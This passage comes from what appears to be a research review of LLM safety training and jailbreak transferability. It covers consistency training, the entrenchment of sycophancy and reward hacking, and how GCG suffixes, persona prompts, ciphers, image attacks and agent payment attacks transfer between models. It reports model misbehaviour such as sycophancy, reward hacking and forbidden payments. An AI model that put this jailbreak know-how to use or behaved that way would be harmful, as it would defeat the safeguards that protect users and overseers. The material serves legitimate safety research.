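The studies so far tested cues that pointed to wrong answers, so they couldn't show whether a model had learned to judge cues or only to disregard them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with output, activation, attention and rate-matching training. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 predictions held.

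They added a hint to questions that a model had got wrong without one, naming either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training greatly reduced both rates, by about the same amount. Across methods, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to 7 percentage points.

All four methods reduced the use of helpful cues on both models, as Gupta and colleagues had predicted. This result could be predicted from the loss functions, because a model minimizes every one of them by ignoring the cue. An intentional description of the defense, in which the model has learned not to be swayed by bad advice, would predict that good advice keeps its influence. Gupta and colleagues also tried output training with targets that depended on whether the cue was correct, but this mostly weakened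 the whole effect instead of making it selective.

"Irrelevant" therefore describes the developer's view of the cue more than anything the model has learned. A fictional frame never makes a request for bomb-making instructions acceptable, so a model loses little by ignoring the frame. But a user's opinion about a fact can be good evidence, and training a model to ignore such opinions makes it worse at using that evidence. Prompts and steering against sycophancy had the same drawback.

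The cue's position also mattered. All the training cues came before the question. When the test cue did too, every method removed at least 80 percent of the harmful effect. When the cue came after the answer options, activation and attention training removed only 14 to 28 percent. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. Varying the cue's position during output training also protected against cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the protection against cues at the front.

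Gautam and colleagues' rejection-trained model had a similar weakness. When biographical facts came before a question, its answers were better aligned than the untrained model's, scoring 62.5 compared with 52.6. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The order would make little difference to a person who had learned not to be drawn into a role.

Gupta and colleagues also studied a small group of attention heads that carry cues to the answer and are present before any safety training. After consistency training, they reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected between 60 and 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. The training had weakened the cue's effect through these heads but had not eliminated it. The team's more detailed mechanistic predictions were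 less accurate. They had expected the heads that read the cue to attend to it at least 30 percent less after activation or attention training, but the drop was 11 to 14 percent.

### Entrenching a fault

Consistency training treats the answer the model gives without the irrelevant cue as correct. If the original model answered 5 to the sum without the expert, output training would teach it to answer 5 with the expert too. Irpan and colleagues recognized that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model being trained already has a fault (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026).

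They first trained open models to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained a model on arithmetic problems in which users gave correct answers and the assistant confirmed them. The model then confirmed wrong answers too. Other models learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking) or picked up broad misbehavior from narrow harmful data. The table shows the average change in each fault's rate after consistency training, in percentage points over 20 runs.

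| Existing fault | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehavior | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation training made sycophancy worse in 18 of the 20 runs. Output training made it worse in 13, which could be due to chance. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses faults that vary between contexts and strengthens those that stay the same. As evidence, they compared the answers of a small and a large model on identical prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

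They explain the contrast with the 2025 results by noting that Irpan and colleagues started from models whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic, while their own models' clean answers often were. Their printed example leaves this explanation incomplete because its clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The prompt includes no user's answer to agree with, so it isn't clear what a sycophantic reply would be.

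The danger may be smaller for ordinary assistants. On Llama models without instruction training, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points, but on the instruction-tuned versions the average change was close to zero. Africa and Mani still recommend correcting sycophancy first and testing again afterward. Irpan and colleagues guarded against entrenchment by keeping only jailbreak examples where the model refused the clean request. Although the model writes its own training answers, someone still has to decide which ones are good enough to use.

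## Which attacks transfer between models

Unlike consistency training, which compares one model's answers to two versions of a prompt, studies of transfer give the same prompt to different models. Using these studies to test the intentional and mechanistic descriptions requires first deriving specific predictions from each description.

### What each description predicts

If an attack works by persuading the model, it should succeed on any model trained on human writing, and a paraphrase that keeps the argument should work about as well as the original. Such an attack might work even better on more capable models, as Zeng and colleagues suggested, although stronger safety training could hide the effect.

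An attack that exploits a quirk in how a model parses its input should transfer only to models that share the source of the quirk, such as a tokenizer, a chat template or training data. It should also fail when its wording changes.

A third possibility is that separately built models represent text in similar ways because they learned from similar data. A prompt that leads one model to represent a harmful request as harmless would then tend to have the same effect on another. Readable attacks would transfer widely, and still work when reworded in many ways, for a purely mechanistic reason. Broad transfer is therefore not evidence for either the intentional or the mechanistic description over the other.

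| Question | Persuasion | Parsing quirk | Shared representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models does the attack transfer to? | Any trained on human writing | Those with the same tokenizer, template or training | Those that represent ordinary text similarly |
| Does it survive a paraphrase? | Yes, if the argument survives | No | Yes, if the internal representation changes little |
| Does readable text without an argument transfer? | Rarely | Only with a shared quirk | Often |

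### Gibberish suffixes

Early results on GCG's machine-generated suffixes fit neither main description well. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on a small Vicuna model nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, as expected if the models shared a quirk. But suffixes optimized on two Vicuna models also worked 66 percent of the time on Google's PaLM-2, and the suffixes in general worked across different vocabularies and architectures. A quirk of the Vicuna models doesn't explain this well, and neither does persuasion, since the suffixes contain no argument that a person could follow.

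Later tests found much less transfer. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GCG's success dropped sharply on models other than the Vicuna model it was optimized on. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested 13 open models. They optimized suffixes on the same groups of models Zou and colleagues used, then measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero.

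Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, which share a tokenizer and much of their training. This is weak evidence against the parsing account, because even the suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimized directly on the 13B model raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

The target's training method mattered more than its resemblance to the source. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted suffixes, while models that had only imitated example answers were highly susceptible. Requests without a suffix did not reveal this difference. An imitation of Llama-2's chat model gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2 percent of such requests across five safety tests. A suffix may therefore work on a second model only because that model is poorly defended.

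In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin et al. (2025) attribute the limited transfer to overfitting, meaning the search tunes a string too closely to one model's parameters.

### Why images transfer worse than text

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why only some attacks transfer. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into *H* activations φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*). A second network has activations *Q*<sup>−1</sup>φ(*x*) and weights *Q*<sup>T</sup>*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

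An attack that changes *x* harms both networks equally. An attack that adds δ directly to the activations changes the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ. If *Q* is a random rotation and δ is the most harmful change of its size for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(π*H*)) times that on the first, where *H* is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that is 1.2 percent, and half of the time the output moves in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants.

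Experiments largely supported this. Gupta and colleagues optimized 80 vectors that go into a language model in place of words. The vectors jailbroke the model they were made for, but seldom worked on others with the same number of activations. They also optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept both text and images, and tested the suffixes on 14 other models. Success rates ranged from zero to 100 percent. They tended to be higher on models built around the same language model as the source, but sharing an image component made little difference.

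Image attacks transfer poorly, which makes them more like the vectors than like text attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, says that text enters through a shared tokenizer, while each model maps images into its activations in its own way. An earlier study of more than 40 vision-language models found little or no transfer of image jailbreaks, according to a summary by MATS, a research training program. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found similarly little transfer with altered images that make safety filters flag harmless content. The images fooled the filter they were made for 76 to 86 percent of the time and other filters at most 3.7 percent of the time. The study attributes the gap to the filters' different image encoders, which is what a parsing account would predict.

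For text, the argument requires only that two models respond similarly to the same words, and similar training data would make them do so. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, found that PAIR's readable prompts, developed on Vicuna, transferred better than GCG's suffixes to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The paper already attributed this to the prompts' meaning, which it considered likely to exploit similar weaknesses in models trained on similar data. This explanation does not depend on whether the prompts are persuasive.

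### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested the third possibility on 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They made more than 10,000 prompts by applying 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model.

They measured similarity on harmless prompts only. In a talk recorded by Bau Lab (2026), Angell explained that they ran 10,000 such prompts through each model and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token. For every prompt they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. If *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) are the neighbors of prompt *i* in models A and B, a measure of this kind is

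similarity = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / 100

where *n* is the number of prompts. A similarity of 0.28 means that the models agree on 28 of the 100 neighbors on average. Two unrelated models would agree on about one.

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. It was a good predictor for all of the most similar pairs. Among less similar pairs, its accuracy varied widely and was sometimes just as good. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell said in the talk that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for some other cause.

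The team therefore tried to change the similarity between models by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards. When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred to the teacher more often, and the same happened with two other pairs. Transfer of GCG suffixes optimized on the student also rose, only slightly for the smallest pair but by roughly half or more for the larger ones.

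The suffix result is the best evidence for shared representations, because nobody had made the suffixes more persuasive. But Angell and colleagues report no control in which the student learned from an unrelated third model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself. They first wrote that raising similarity "causally increases transfer", but changed "causally" to "systematically" in the 2026 version.

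Someone in the talk's audience raised the more basic objection that a model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, yet would refuse harmful requests only afterward. Similarity on harmless text therefore can't be enough to predict transfer, as Meade and colleagues' results on training methods also suggest.

### Personas and ciphers

Persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode the request or strip out its vowels. Angell and colleagues conclude that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on the quirks of particular models.

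In the talk, Angell counted PAIR and the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues among the persona-style attacks, so an advocate of the intentional description could also cite the result as evidence. However, one well-known persona prompt, which has the model play an amoral character, worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. An advocate who thinks the persona persuades models would have to explain why it didn't work as well on most of them.

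Ciphers may also have failed simply because models couldn't decode the request, which they must do before they can give a harmful answer. Angell noted that heavy disguise can leave a model unsure what the user wants. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that telling a jailbroken model to decode the question before reasoning about it often gave the best results with ciphers, but that less capable models seemed unable to benefit from this. So an attack that works better on models that understand more doesn't necessarily work by persuading them.

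Persona prompts differ from ciphers in two ways, since they are readable and they try to influence the model. Readable prompts that make no argument would separate the effects of these two differences. *PAST2HARM* (2026) rewrites requests to image generators in the past tense, which gives the model no reason to comply. Its prompts succeeded more than half of the time on a model they had not been written for. This favors shared representations over persuasion as the explanation for transfer, but image generators may differ from chat models.

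### Transfer to newer models

Results on newer models vary greatly with the type of attack. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) evolved a persona on GPT-4o mini and found that it cut refusals by 70 percent on GPT-4o and by 50 percent on Qwen2.5 14B. *JailBound* (2026) optimized its attacks on Qwen2.5 14B and transferred them unchanged to other models, where they succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considerably more often on several open models. Part of that gap may come from filters around the commercial model rather than from how the model itself represents text. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its image attack transferred only to a limited extent to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it attributes partly to their much larger size.

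Attacks can transfer much better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found this asymmetry when replaying simulated conversations between open models, and model size alone did not explain the direction. Conversations evolved against a single open model also succeeded at high rates on closed commercial models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attacking model and found that its strategies transferred better to other model families when it practiced against better-defended targets or against two targets at once. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that attacks chosen on small models transferred well to larger models in the same family.

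These asymmetries are a problem for any account based on similarity alone, because similarity is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which hides the difference. A better account would consider both how similar the models are and how well the target is defended.

Transfer is much rarer when success requires an agent to take an action. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models that handled payments. Only 10 single-message attacks and 73 longer conversations got any model to make a forbidden payment, and none worked on more than five models. A longer conversation that worked on one model worked on any given other model about 9 percent of the time. Attacks transferred far more readily when success only required the model to request the payment. A theory that persuasion should work on every model trained on human text predicts these results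 badly, but so would any theory that ignored the controls around the model.

### Predicting success on a particular model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, came closest to predicting transfer from activations. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models and tested whether each suffix worked on requests it had not been made for. Their main predictor was the suffix's "push" away from the refusal direction,

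push = *a*<sub>plain</sub> · *v* − *a*<sub>suffix</sub> · *v*

where *v* is the refusal direction and *a* is the activations at the end of the prompt, without and with the suffix. If the product falls from 5 to 2, the push is 3. They combined this with the plain request's alignment with the refusal direction and the size of the suffix's shift in other directions.

They also tried to predict success from how close in meaning the new request was to the request the suffix was made for. The table gives the share of variation in success that each set of predictors explained, with 1 meaning all of it.

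| Where the suffixes were made and tested | Similar meaning | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.048 | 0.688 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.000 | 0.495 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.035 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.008 | 0.194 |
| Made on Llama 3.2, tested on Qwen | not reported | 0.354 |
| Made on Qwen, tested on Llama 3.2 | not reported | 0.040 |

When suffixes from Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, which would raise a 10 percent chance to 30 percent. Suffixes from Qwen succeeded too rarely on Llama 3.2 for the regression to find any significant effect.

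Ball and colleagues then changed GCG to favor a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.38 to 2.14 percent at the best setting, a modest gain. But the study doesn't compare activations with persuasiveness. Two requests can be close in meaning without either being persuasive, and a gibberish suffix would rate low on persuasiveness however well it worked.

It is harder to predict success for unfamiliar kinds of attack. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on nine kinds of jailbreak and tested them on a tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70 percent and often worse than guessing. But a 2026 study by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, as summarized by the Munich research center MCML, found that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreak weakened quite different kinds, apparently because effective jailbreaks all make the prompt seem less harmful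 to the model. Both results can be right because adjusting one shared direction may weaken many attacks without revealing which of them would have succeeded.

Predictions can also be made without activations. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) maps 79 models by how similar their answers are. Using 50 test prompts instead of 2,622, its method picked out the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where guessing would give about 0.25. The prediction combined the map with the attack success rate on those 50 prompts, and the success rate received 84 percent of the weight, so the map contributed less than the score suggests. The map helped most when five or fewer prompts were available.

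Answers to harmless prompts were about as informative for the map as answers to harmful ones. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding, based on activations, that models share general tendencies. However, Helm and colleagues predicted each model's overall vulnerability, not whether a particular attack would transfer.

A direct comparison would need two forecasts of whether each attack will work on a given model, one based on the model's activations and the other on ratings from people who judge how persuasive the attack is without knowing its results. If the activation-based forecast is 80 percent, the ratings-based forecast is 30 percent, and the attack succeeds, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.49. The average errors over many attacks and models that neither forecast was fitted to would show which description predicts better.

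The activation forecast has an unfair advantage if it uses activations recorded while the model reads the attack. Persuasion, if it happens, must also change those activations, so the forecast could be accurate even if the attack worked by persuasion. A fairer version would use only the model's similarity to other models on harmless text and its record against earlier attacks. Researchers could then check whether adding the persuasiveness ratings reduces the error.

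The jailbreaks that Angell and colleagues used would suit this test. They include persuasive rewrites and ciphers, but also readable prompts that make no argument, such as requests to write a Wikipedia article on the forbidden subject. Angell and colleagues already have results for all of them on 20 models, so the test mainly needs the ratings.
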